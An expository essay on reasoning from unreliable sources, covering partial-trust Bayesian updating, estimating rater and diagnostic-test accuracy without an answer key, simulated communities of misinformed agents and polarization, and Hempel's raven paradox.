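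Acemoglu and colleagues argue that more reports of "true" can count against a hypothesis. To answer the objection that nobody interprets evidence this way, they give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. An agent that had ruled out faulty instruments would keep treating each new positive reading as confirmation. It would also keep expecting the frequency of positive readings it had originally assumed, however different the actual frequency was.

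### Bayes' rule without complete trust

The inspectors' doubts depend on having another explanation. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, study an agent that has received a description of how a source works but also considers an alternative. They prove that if the agent meets certain consistency conditions but isn't completely confident in the description, it must apply Bayes' rule to a weighted mixture of the description and the alternative.

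Suppose a dealer hears that an appraiser is right 80% of the time. The dealer thinks there is a 0.75 probability that this description is true and a 0.25 probability that the appraiser guesses at random, so the appraiser's overall probability of being right is 0.725. If one coin in ten is forged, a report of "forged" raises the probability of forgery to 0.23, compared with 0.31 for a dealer who fully accepts the description. The report also lowers the dealer's confidence in the description from 0.75 to 0.61, because when so few coins are forged, an appraiser who guesses is more likely to say "forged" than one who is right 80% of the time.

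This gives a Bayesian explanation for one form of confirmation bias. People with strong opinions lose confidence in the description whenever a report contradicts those opinions. As a result, when the description is correct and the alternative is less accurate, as in this example, they become even more confident in their opinions on average. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust what they had heard about a source.

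Their result supports the exact treatment as a standard of rationality because it derives that treatment from conditions on consistent choice. But it leaves the agent free to choose the alternative, and this choice determines how much the agent can learn from repeated reports. If the alternative is an appraiser who always guesses, a long record from an appraiser who is right 80% of the time will reveal the truth. If the alternative is an appraiser who is wrong 80% of the time, the symmetry returns, and the same record can never multiply the dealer's odds by more than 0.75/0.25, or 3.

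## Many questions and no answer key: diagnostic tests and raters

A dealer who cannot tell an honest appraiser from a consistent liar by the reports on one coin has a better chance if the same appraiser judges many coins. The dealer can then compare how often the appraiser says "genuine" with how often coins on this market are genuine, even if nobody ever learns which answers were right.

### Working out reliability from a base rate

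Suppose a share *b* of the coins are genuine, and the appraiser is right with probability *r* about genuine and forged coins alike. The appraiser says "genuine" when right about a genuine coin or wrong about a forged one, so the share of "genuine" reports, *q*, is:

*q* = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for the reliability gives:

*r* = (*q* − 1 + *b*) / (2*b* − 1)

If 90% of the coins are genuine and the appraiser calls 74% of them genuine, the appraiser's reliability is 0.64/0.8, or 0.8. An appraiser who was right only 20% of the time would call 26% of the coins genuine, so the dealer can tell the two appraisers apart without checking any coins.

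The dealer does need roughly the right base rate. Someone who wrongly thinks that 80% of the coins are genuine calculates a reliability of 0.9. Overestimating the base rate does less harm, since 0.95 gives a reliability of 0.77 and 1 gives 0.74. Any assumed base rate between 0.26 and 0.74 gives no possible reliability, so the dealer at least knows that something is wrong. If exactly half the coins are genuine, every appraiser, however reliable, calls half of them genuine, and the formula divides by zero.

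A base rate near one half also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 coins and an appraiser who is right 80% of the time, the typical error in the estimate is about 0.055 when 90% of the coins are genuine and about 0.25 when 60% are. The dealer would need about 20 times as many coins in the second market to get the same precision as in the first.

Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, derived the same formula for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. They proved that the estimate converges on the true reliability as unchecked items accumulate, provided that the categories are not all equally common and the user knows the base rate. They also assumed that the classifier beats chance and is equally accurate on every category. With two categories and one source, the formula doesn't need the assumption that the source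 beats chance, as the example of the appraiser who is right 20% of the time shows.

Equal accuracy matters more. Suppose an appraiser recognises 90% of genuine coins but only 70% of forgeries. In a market where 90% of the coins are genuine, this appraiser calls 84% of them genuine, but many other pairs of accuracies would produce the same figure. Donmez and colleagues show that a second market with a different known base rate identifies the right pair. If 60% of the coins there are genuine, the appraiser calls 66% of them genuine, and only accuracies of 90% and 70% fit both markets.

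In their simulations, slightly wrong base rates did little harm, and errors towards one half hurt more than errors away from it. A follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010), found that large errors made a related method for training classifiers ineffective. Donmez and colleagues' 2010 experiments on real data included programs trained to judge reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and then tested on reviews of another. Knowing only that 75% of the reviews were positive, they estimated each program's error rate to within 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Estimates that assumed the programs would do as well as they had on their training reviews were off by 0.22 to 0.30.

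### Working out a base rate from reliability

Health officials often face the reverse problem. They know roughly how accurate a test is and want the disease's *prevalence*, meaning its base rate in a population. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. Their correction is:

prevalence = (share of positive tests + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

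In an example from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, 12.5% of people test positive on a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The prevalence is then 0.075/0.75, or 10%. If only 4% had tested positive, the formula would give a negative prevalence, because about 5% of a healthy population should get false positives. The centre warns that exact figures for sensitivity and specificity are very hard to obtain.

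The same correction works for the taxicab witness, who says "blue" after 29% of accidents and is right 80% of the time about either colour. The share of blue cabs is (0.29 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6, or 15%.

Someone who knows neither the base rate nor the reliability cannot use either formula. Swapping *b* and *r* does not change *q*, so a record in which an appraiser called 74% of coins genuine fits a base rate of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.8 exactly as well as a base rate of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9. It also fits if only 10% of the coins are genuine and the appraiser is right 20% of the time.

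### Two tests in two populations

A second source can make up for the missing base rate. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, considered a new medical test that doctors can compare only with an older test whose error rates are also unknown. Each test has two unknown error rates, and each population has an unknown prevalence. Two tests on the same person have four possible combinations of results, and the shares of the four add up to 1, so each population provides three independent figures.

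| Tests | Populations | Independent figures | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

With a single test, there are always more unknowns than figures, because each new population adds one of each. With two tests, two populations are enough to work out the unknowns if the populations differ in prevalence and each test has the same error rates in both.

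Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. In a school district in the southern United States, the tests agreed on 542 of 555 people, nearly all of them negative. In a Missouri sanatorium, 887 of 1,322 people were positive on both. From these counts alone, they estimated that prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%.

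They could check the last two figures against 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, both well within the margin of error. The check does not cover false positives. The example was also easy, since Hui and Walter got similar results for the Tine test by a cruder method that treats the Mantoux test as perfect.

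Their equations have a second solution that fits the counts just as well, in which 97% of the people in the school district have tuberculosis and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, which they consider reasonable for any test that doctors find useful.

### Three raters

With three sources, one population is enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for medical records, where different observers may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows the true one. Researchers now use the same model for diagnostic tests and for people who label data.

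The method relies on how often the raters agree. Two appraisers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their reliabilities are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and their errors are independent, their agreement rate satisfies:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2*r*₁ − 1) × (2*r*₂ − 1)

The base rate does not appear in this equation. Suppose half the coins on a market are forged, so that the formula for a single appraiser fails. Ann, Ben and Cal each judge the same 100 coins. All three agree on 45 of them. Ann disagrees with the other two on 13, Ben on 21 and Cal on 21. Ann therefore agrees with Ben on 66 coins and with Cal on 66, while Ben and Cal agree on 58. Multiplying the equations for Ann's two pairs and dividing by the equation for Ben and Cal leaves only Ann's reliability:

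(2*r* − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64

Ann is therefore right either 90% or 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% or 30% for Ben and Cal.

This shortcut works because each appraiser is equally accurate on both kinds of coin. Dawid and Skene's model allows unequal error rates and any number of categories, and they fitted it with the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which improves a guess step by step. With Ann, Ben and Cal, it goes as follows:

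1. Take the majority verdict on each coin as a provisional answer. Ann is in the majority on 87 coins, and Ben and Cal on 79 each, so their provisional reliabilities are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79.
2. Use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each verdict is, given those reliabilities. When Ann stands alone, the odds that Ben and Cal are right are (0.79/0.21)² / (0.87/0.13), or 2.1, a probability of 0.68.
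3. Recalculate each reliability, using these probabilities instead of the majority's verdicts. A coin on which Ann stands alone now counts as 0.32 of a correct answer for her. Her reliability becomes 0.85, and Ben's and Cal's become 0.74.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

A dealer who didn't know the base rate would also re-estimate it in each round, as the average probability that a coin is forged. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", though *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a run may end without finding the best-fitting solution. In this example, the reliabilities are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.71 after seven rounds, and it takes dozens more rounds to come close to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7.

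The final reliabilities, which the dealer learns without checking any coins, change some of the verdicts. When Ann disagrees with both Ben and Cal, she has a 0.62 probability of being right, so the majority is wrong on about 8 of those 13 coins. Following Ann on those coins gives about 90 correct answers in 100, compared with 87 for majority voting.

### What takes the place of the base rate

The dealer has had to make other assumptions instead, including one that settles whether Ann is right 90% or 10% of the time. The agreement rates would be the same if all three appraisers were usually wrong, and an algorithm that started by reversing every majority verdict would end with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide to fitting such models, recommends a prior that favours raters who are better than chance. *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised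 Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021) describes a method that requires only that more than half of the classifiers be right more often than wrong. Assuming this takes far less knowledge than specifying an exact base rate, but no number of unchecked reports could confirm it.

The methods also assume that accuracy is stable. Hui and Walter's method requires that a test miss the same share of cases in a school as in a sanatorium. This would be false if advanced disease were easier to detect and more common in the sanatorium. The cases must also fall into distinct categories. *AGORA* (2026), which concerns AI systems that rate the quality of answers, points out that Dawid and Skene's model is wrong when quality is a matter of degree. More ratings then only bring the model's estimates closer to the set of categories that best fits the ratings.

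The most troublesome assumption is *conditional independence*. It means that once the truth about a case is fixed, one source's answer gives no further information about another's. For example, if a coin is forged, Cal must be no more likely to miss the forgery when Ben has missed it. The sources' answers will still be correlated overall, because they all depend on the truth.

Suppose Cal secretly copies Ben, who is right 70% of the time. They agree on every coin, and each agrees with Ann on 66%. The calculation from agreement rates gives Ben and Cal a reliability of 1 and Ann a reliability of 0.66. The dealer would therefore side with Ben and Cal whenever Ann disagrees with them, even though Ann is the best appraiser.

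Errors can be dependent without any copying. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain that severe infections are often easier to detect, so several tests may miss the same mild cases. Another parasite may cause false positives on several tests, and tests that work by the same mechanism may fail together. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, although their own example used two skin tests.

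Something similar happened with the product reviews. In simulations with independent errors, estimating all the classifiers' error rates together was more accurate than estimating them one at a time, as expected. On the reviews it was less accurate, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.10, which Donmez and colleagues attribute to dependence between the classifiers.

### How much dependent errors matter

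Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They varied the tests' accuracy, the prevalence, the number of patients and the strength of the dependence, producing 504,000 data sets, and analysed each as though the tests' errors were independent. The analysis typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by about 0.09, and in some settings by as much as 0.4.

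The stated uncertainty was even more misleading. Intervals that should have contained the true sensitivity 95% of the time contained it only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5%, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Researchers often look for this problem by checking which pairs of tests agree more than the fitted model predicts. In the simulations, the most sensitive of these checks flagged the dependent pair in 12% of data sets and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 65%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain why using a case where all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Dependence raises the agreement between the first two tests from 82% to 87%. The model accounts for most of this increase by overestimating the accuracy of those tests, and also changes its estimates for the other two. It then predicts that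 the other two will agree 79% of the time, but they actually agree 82% of the time, so they appear to be the dependent pair.

These simulations used strong dependence, with correlations of 0.5 or 0.9 among patients who had the disease. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), however, found that the bias is generally small when a patient characteristic, such as severity, moderately affects both tests. *Effects of Dependent Errors in the Assessment of Diagnostic-Test Performance* also found relatively small bias in many cases, with the exception of population screening, where prevalence and specificity may both be low. In the 2024 simulations, the bias nearly vanished in some settings where the two independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

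Going back to a single trusted test is not a safe alternative. Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests, one of them modelled on a laboratory culture that missed about a third of infections but rarely gave a false positive. When they analysed the results as though the culture were perfect, their estimates of the other tests' specificity were at least 10% too low, because every infection the culture missed counted as a false positive for any test that caught it. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

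But a model has to allow for dependence between the right tests, and the data may not show which those are. Four tests in one population supply 15 independent figures. A model with independent errors has nine unknowns, and allowing every pair of tests to be dependent, separately among healthy and diseased people, raises the total to 21. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this with priors that pull each dependence towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked reasonably well when only diseased people's results were dependent, but in more complex cases the calculations often failed to settle on an answer. Models that included the correct pairs from the start did much better than ones that assumed independence, though their performance varied.

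Choosing those pairs requires knowing how the tests work. One of the data sets behind the 2026 simulations comes from four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Two detect antibodies, so both are likely to miss a patient who has produced few. The other two are more likely to be positive when many parasites are circulating. A researcher who knows this can allow for dependence in two pairs instead of all six.

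## Knowing how common unreliable sources are: simulated communities

People often know that some of their sources are unreliable without knowing which ones. A doctor may learn that one colleague in four misreports results and still have no reason to suspect anyone in particular. This prior knowledge is about the sources rather than the hypothesis. Philosophers call it *higher-order evidence*, because it concerns the quality of other evidence, and they disagree about how to use it.

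### A new drug and unreliable colleagues

In *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) simulated communities that know how common unreliable sources are. In one illustration, an old drug cures half of all patients. A new drug cures 50.1%, but the doctors can't rule out that it cures only 49.9%. Each of 64 doctors starts with a random probability that the new drug is better. At every step, the doctors who put this probability above 0.5 give the new drug to 64 patients and report the number of recoveries to everyone else. The others use the old drug and so produce no evidence about the new one.

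A run ends when every doctor is more than 99% sure that the new drug is better, when every doctor gives that a probability below 0.5, or after 20,000 steps. If all the doctors' probabilities fall below 0.5, the mistake is permanent, because nobody tries the new drug again.

On average, 75%, 50% or 25% of the doctors report honestly. The rest are either misinformants or disinformants. Misinformants report noise, equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each patient. Disinformants report every recovery as a death and vice versa, so their reports tend to point away from the truth.

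All the doctors know what share of their colleagues is honest. In some simulations they disregard this and update by Bayes' rule as though every report were true. Ball and colleagues call this strategy "gullible", but some philosophers defend it, on the grounds that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a specific reason for doubt. In other simulations the doctors distrust every report equally. They use Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, with the share of honest colleagues, *s*, as the probability that a report is true:

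new belief = *s* × (belief if the report is true) + (1 − *s*) × (belief if the report is false)

Suppose a doctor with a belief of 0.5 hears that 36 of a colleague's 64 patients recovered. A trusting doctor moves to 0.508. If half the colleagues are honest, a distrusting doctor moves to 0.504. An exact calculation would weight what an honest colleague would report against what an unreliable one would, as in the result of Noor and Yang. If the unreliable colleagues are misinformants, who report noise, the exact answer is also 0.504. If they are disinformants, who lie, it is 0.5, because the report is as likely to be reversed as honest. The distrusting rule is therefore a good approximation for misinformants, but it does not distinguish them from disinformants.

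Ball and colleagues ran each setting 500 times. When every doctor was honest, 97.8% of runs ended with the right answer, after a median of 321 steps. The table gives the results with unreliable doctors. The percentages cover only runs that reached agreement, and the medians cover only runs that reached the right answer.

| Unreliable doctors | Share honest | Right answer, trusting | Right answer, distrusting | Median steps, trusting | Median steps, distrusting |
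|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformants | 75% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 399 | 450 |
| | 50% | 86.2% | 97.7% | 597 | 610 |
| | 25% | 70.0% | 96.9% | 847 | 1,315 |
| Disinformants | 75% | 87.2% | 97.6% | 610 | 415 |
| | 50% | 39.8% | 98.4% | 1,118 | 633 |
| | 25% | 1.8% | 93.8% | 459 | 1,238 |

Knowing how common misinformants were made almost no difference to accuracy when most doctors were honest, but a large difference when most were not. Noise cancels out in the long run, but trusting doctors overreact to it in the meantime. One unlucky stretch can push all their credences below 0.5, which ends the trials. Someone who kept receiving reports regardless of what they believed would have time to recover.

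Distrust also slowed communities down, because it weakened the honest reports along with the others. With 25% of doctors honest, distrusting communities took about 50% longer to reach the truth, and 43 of their 500 runs had not reached agreement by the time limit, compared with 2 of the trusting runs. Even if all 43 count as failures, the distrusting doctors were right in 89% of runs, compared with 70% for the trusting ones.

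Ball and colleagues conclude that distrust makes a community more accurate but typically slower. Their figures support this for misinformants. With disinformants, however, the distrusting communities were faster when 75% or 50% of doctors were honest. When 25% were honest, the median for trusting communities is based on only nine successful runs.

The success of distrust against disinformants is also hard to explain. When half the doctors reverse their results, the reports follow the same pattern whichever drug is better. If the new drug were worse, the honest doctors would report what the disinformants report now, and vice versa. Doctors who weigh all colleagues equally can therefore learn nothing from them about which drug is better. Their own patients provide little evidence, typically multiplying the odds by only about 1.4 over 633 steps. Yet 98.4% of the runs that reached agreement ended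 with everyone more than 99% sure of the right answer. Either the program did not follow the published rule, or the community drifted towards the new drug regardless of the evidence. The simulations cannot rule this drift out, because the new drug was better in every run. The results for misinformants are better evidence that knowing the share of unreliable sources helps.

Knowing the share of unreliable sources is also less useful when a few sources reach many people. Ball and colleagues ran trusting agents on a network based on emails among 1,005 people at a European research institution, with ten runs per setting. Without unreliable agents, the average belief in the truth reached 0.7 after a median of 1,250 steps. The median rose to 2,000 steps both when about a quarter of the agents, chosen at random, were misinformants and when only the ten agents with the most outgoing links were disinformants.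 An agent that knew only that 1% of sources were unreliable would hardly discount any report, so it would gain much more from knowing which ten to doubt.

### Fifty agents over fifty steps

In 2019, von Sydow and colleagues simulated agents that have no information about how common unreliable sources are. Some use Olsson's equations to judge each source by what it says, and the others keep their trust fixed at 0.66. Each group has 50 agents in a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few connect distant parts of the group. At each of 50 steps, every agent has a 10% chance of receiving a report from the world. An agent whose belief in either answer passes 0.8 also has a 25% chance of stating that answer to its neighbours. Each agent has a double that receives the same reports from the world but never communicates with other agents.

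The agents started with a belief of 0.5. The researchers ran 100 groups at each of four reliability levels for reports from the world: 0.33, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90. They measured accuracy as the agents' average belief in the truth.

At a reliability of 0.66, communicating agents that updated their trust were ahead after about 20 steps, followed by communicating agents with fixed trust. Both kinds of isolated agents were well behind. Later in the 50 steps, the communicating fixed-trust agents overtook the updating ones. At 0.80 and 0.90, communicating agents that updated their trust also led early, but they did not visibly fall behind later. The results at 0.33 mirrored those at 0.66, with communicating and updating making agents believe the false answer sooner.

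The updating agents lost their lead at 0.66 because some groups polarized, with one camp becoming confident of the truth and the other of the falsehood. These camps did not come back together, which kept the average below 1 however long the run continued. In most runs, though, the whole group moved towards the truth, and communication often helped agents recover from misleading first reports.

Von Sydow and colleagues expect the order at 0.66 to reverse completely in the long run, though they did not simulate this. Isolated fixed-trust agents would then come first, and communicating agents that update their trust would come last. The isolated fixed-trust agents will approach certainty of the truth, as such agents always do when more than half of their reports are right. The forecast for isolated updating agents is less certain because they could get stuck in a spiral of distrust.

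The researchers disagreed about whether doing better early is worth doing worse later. A method that makes people confident quickly helps someone who has to decide whether a tiger is in the forest, but it makes people confident of falsehoods just as quickly when their sources are bad. The measure also favours methods that do better early, because it penalizes confident mistakes in polarized groups only lightly.

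### How a dissenter comes to look like a liar

The agents in these simulations have no motive for distrusting anyone. They start with the same opinions, follow the same rules and have no loyalties, so the first differences between them arise by chance. At a reliability of 0.66, the first three reports would all be false for about 4% of agents, or two in a group of 50. Three false reports are enough to make an updating agent start telling its neighbours the wrong answer.

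Suppose an agent's belief in the true answer is 0.9, and its mean trust in a neighbour is 2/3. The neighbour keeps saying "false".

| Messages of "false" so far | Belief in the true answer | Mean trust in the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

As with the dealer who came to distrust an honest appraiser, the agent's trust in the neighbour is below one half after two messages, so the agent treats the third "false" as evidence for "true". The neighbour, whose belief in the false answer may also be 0.9, updates in the same way whenever the agent says "true". From then on, every message between them moves their beliefs further apart, while each gains trust in the neighbours who agree with them.

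Distrust doesn't have this effect in every model. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes agents that exchange evidence and doubt it more when it comes from someone whose beliefs are further from their own. If the gap in belief is *d*, and *m* measures how quickly mistrust grows with the gap, the probability that an agent gives to the reported evidence is:

1 − (*d* × *m*, or 1 if that is smaller) × (1 − prior probability of the evidence)

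Suppose the agent already gave the evidence a probability of 0.75 and *m* = 2. A report from a colleague at a gap of 0.25 raises this to 0.875, while one at a gap of 0.5 or more leaves it at 0.75. These agents ignore colleagues whose beliefs are far from their own, but never treat their reports as evidence for the opposite. The distrusting doctors also discount what they hear, but by the same amount for everyone, so disagreement does not reduce their trust in each other.

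### Polarization without distrust

In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) argues that belief-based updating drives polarization when agents also allow for sources that are systematically wrong. He adds that polarization can occur while a group's beliefs become more accurate overall, which fits the early lead of the updating agents. But he also describes evidence that trust updating is not the only cause. In the simulations for *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, all 285 kinds of group polarized to some degree, and switching off trust updating slowed polarization but didn't stop it.

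In their 2024 study, Hahn and colleagues separated the effects of trust updating and communication on polarization by again comparing communicating agents with isolated doubles. They counted a group as polarized if at least one agent gave the hypothesis a probability above 0.999 and at least one gave it a probability below 0.001. Isolated agents with fixed trust never polarized, while isolated agents that updated their trust sometimes did. Communication had a larger effect than trust updating and polarized even fixed-trust agents, who cannot come to distrust anyone. A cluster of these agents can keep a false belief by repeating it to one another, because each counts a neighbour's message as independent evidence. Trust updating and communication together could produce more polarization than the sum of their separate effects.

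Polarization also increased as the network grew from 30 to 90 agents. Hahn and colleagues argue that size alone is not responsible, because isolated fixed-trust agents did not polarize more in larger groups, but this comparison is weak. An isolated agent needs 11 more reports on one side than on the other to pass 0.999 and receives only about five reports, so such agents could hardly polarize in a group of any size. A larger group is also more likely to contain at least one extreme agent on each side. A second measure, the widest gap between neighbouring degrees of belief in the group, gave the same pattern and supports the conclusion better.

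### Would a base rate help a community?

In the 2019 study, the hypothesis was true in every run and all the agents started at 0.5, so the study does not test what a base rate does for a community. It raises the question of whether the speed of agents that communicate and update might combine well with the benefits of prior knowledge found earlier in single agents, but does not answer it.

Later simulations have not settled the question. In the 2024 study, the hypothesis was true in 60% of runs, but the agents still gave it a starting probability of 0.5. Assaad's *Multi-Option Polarization* describes a model whose agents do know the true base rates and the strength of each piece of evidence. In an earlier version with two possible answers, agents who shared only their strongest evidence still polarized, especially when they had few contacts. However, both answers were equally common, so the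 agents would have had the same prior without knowing the base rate. They also didn't need to update their trust, because they already knew how to interpret the evidence.

Perfect knowledge of the sources does not guarantee agreement either. The University of Groningen's *How a free flow of information can amplify incorrect ideas* (2026) describes simulations by Jonas Stein and colleagues in which honest agents exchange observations and interpret them without error. Because the agents meet like-minded agents more often than they meet others, a group that starts out wrong mostly exchanges observations that favour its mistake. Unlimited sharing could make the agents less accurate on average, and limiting how many observations they exchanged reduced the harm.

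In the 2019 model, a base rate could even cause a new problem. An agent that starts from an accurate base rate of 0.95 is already past the threshold of 0.8, so it can begin saying "true" before it receives any reports. Its neighbours would treat each message as independent evidence, although it only repeats the base rate they already have. The group could then become almost certain that the hypothesis is true without any evidence from the world, even in the one case in 20 where it is false.

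## When a black raven counts against "all ravens are black"

The simulations and medical tests can't settle whether every induction rests on knowledge, because all of their agents started with some prior knowledge. A simpler test case is a general law and a single observation that fits it. If any observation could support a law without help from other beliefs, a black raven would surely support "all ravens are black".

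The philosopher Carl Hempel showed in the 1930s and 1940s that this idea leads somewhere strange. Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, sets out the two assumptions behind his paradox:

1. Whatever supports a hypothesis also supports any logically equivalent hypothesis.
2. Any F that is G supports the hypothesis "all F are G".

Philosophers often call the second assumption Nicod's condition, after Jean Nicod. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", since only a non-black raven would refute either one. A white shoe is a non-black non-raven, so by the second assumption it supports the law about non-black things. By the first assumption, it therefore supports the law about ravens too, which means people could gather evidence about ravens without looking at any birds.

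### Good's two worlds

The statistician I. J. Good thought that the second assumption was false. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, asks the reader to imagine knowing that our world is one of two. (He wrote about crows, but the example works equally well with ravens.)

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black ravens | 100 | 1,000 |
| White ravens | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

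Someone picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black raven. The probability of this is 100/1,000,100 in World 1 and 1,000/1,001,001 in World 2. The black raven is 9.99 times as probable in World 2, where one raven is white, so it favours World 2. An agent that started with even odds lowers its probability for "all ravens are black" from 0.5 to 0.09.

Good separates the observation into two pieces of information. The first is that the bird is a raven. Ravens are about ten times as common in World 2, so this divides the odds on the law by about ten. The second is that the raven is black. All ravens are black in World 1 and 1,000 out of 1,001 are black in World 2, so this multiplies the odds by 1.001. The raven's colour does support the law, and Good uses this to explain why instances always seem to support a law, but in this example the colour changes the odds far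 less than finding a raven does.

The agent therefore also needs to know how someone found the bird. If a naturalist deliberately caught a raven and then noted its colour, only the factor of 1.001 would apply, and a black raven would slightly support the law. A randomly drawn black raven would also slightly support the law if both worlds had 1,001 ravens. With Good's original numbers, randomly drawing a bird that isn't a raven supports the law by a factor of about 1.0009, because such birds make up a slightly larger share of World 1 than of World 2.

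### Judging the raven by itself

Hempel replied that Good had changed the evidence by adding a detailed description of two possible worlds. The second assumption concerns only the statement that some object is a raven and is black, "without reference to any other information". Hempel agreed that a larger body of evidence can count against a law even if it includes an instance of the law. For example, a report of one black crow and one white crow counts against "all crows are black". But he found it undeniable that the statement about the black raven, taken alone, supports the law.

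Hempel used the same principle to explain why the white shoe seems absurd as evidence. In a 1945 article, he considered the law that all sodium salts turn a flame yellow. If pure ice is held in a flame and the flame does not turn yellow, the result seems irrelevant to the law, because we already know that ice contains no sodium salt. But if an unidentified substance fails to turn the flame yellow and a chemist then finds no sodium salt in it, most people would count the result in the law's favour. Hempel thought that the shoe would also seem relevant if we could forget that shoes are not ravens.

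Good (1968), in *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*, answered with an imaginary newborn that has no experience of the world but reasons perfectly about logic and probability. The baby works out what a raven would be and decides that there are probably none. "All ravens are black" is then probably true, because a law about ravens has no exceptions if there are no ravens. If ravens do exist, the baby thinks they may well come in several colours. Seeing a black raven would show the baby that ravens exist, and so make it less confident that they are all black.

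The philosopher Patrick Maher later calculated the probabilities for a case like this, using a rule based on Carnap's. His universe has two objects, each with a one in a thousand chance of being a raven and a one in ten chance of being black. "All ravens are black" starts with a probability of 0.9985. When one object proves to be a black raven, the probability falls to 0.8995. The discovery raises the probability that the other object is a raven from 0.001 to 0.33, and the probability that it is black if it is a raven from 0.1 to 0.7. So the black raven is good evidence about the colour of the next raven, but it still lowers the probability of the law, which was almost certain only because ravens were so improbable.

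The baby has no information about the world, so Hempel's reply does not exclude it. But it does have prior probabilities, which have the same effect as information. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (Afshar and Sunehag, 2013) makes the general point that an agent forbidden to know that an object is a raven can still give this a probability close to 1, and will then reason almost as if it knew. Removing all background knowledge would therefore also mean removing every opinion from the prior.

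The usual candidate for an uninformative prior gives every possible arrangement of the world the same probability. Suppose there are ten objects, each equally likely to be a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven, independently of the others. The law that all ravens are black holds if none of the ten is a non-black raven, and the probability of that is 0.75¹⁰, or 0.056. After the agent sees one black raven, only nine objects could be non-black ravens, so the law's probability rises to 0.75⁹, or 0.075.

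Hempel's assumption holds for this agent, but the agent has learned nothing about the other nine objects. Each still has a one in four chance of being a non-black raven, and an unseen object would have the same chance even if the agent had already seen eight black ravens. Seeing a white shoe would have raised the probability of the law by exactly as much. An instance can therefore support a law without any induction, just by leaving one fewer object that could be an exception.

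Afshar and Sunehag conclude that induction from perfect ignorance is impossible. Their conclusion depends on their choice of prior, and they acknowledge that there is no definitive unbiased prior. Laplace's rule gives equal probability to every mix of balls in the urn instead of every arrangement, and an agent that uses it does learn from experience.

### When an instance does support a law

Afshar and Sunehag also ask which background knowledge and priors make the second assumption true. They first consider an agent that has fully examined some objects and found no exception to the law. They prove that a new instance supports the law if it never makes any unexamined object more likely to be an exception, whatever the agent has learned about other objects. The assumption can fail if the instance makes other exceptions more likely, by enough to outweigh ruling out one possible exception.

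They apply this test to everyday beliefs, such as the law that all walnuts are round. Everyone knows that walnuts exist, and seeing a round one makes it less probable that some other object is a walnut of a different shape. The round walnut therefore supports the law. But someone who met an old ogre would have to consider seriously, for the first time, that ogres might exist, including young ones. The old ogre could therefore count against the law that all ogres are old.

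They next suppose that the agent knows how many objects of a certain kind there are. For example, the agent might know that exactly four objects in a bag are not black. Only those four could be counterexamples to the law that all the ravens in the bag are black. If a green apple comes out, one of the four is ruled out as a counterexample, and the apple may also suggest that the bag contains few ravens. The apple therefore supports the law. If a black raven comes out, all four non-black objects are still inside, and ravens seem more common in the bag. The black raven therefore doesn't support the law and may count against it.

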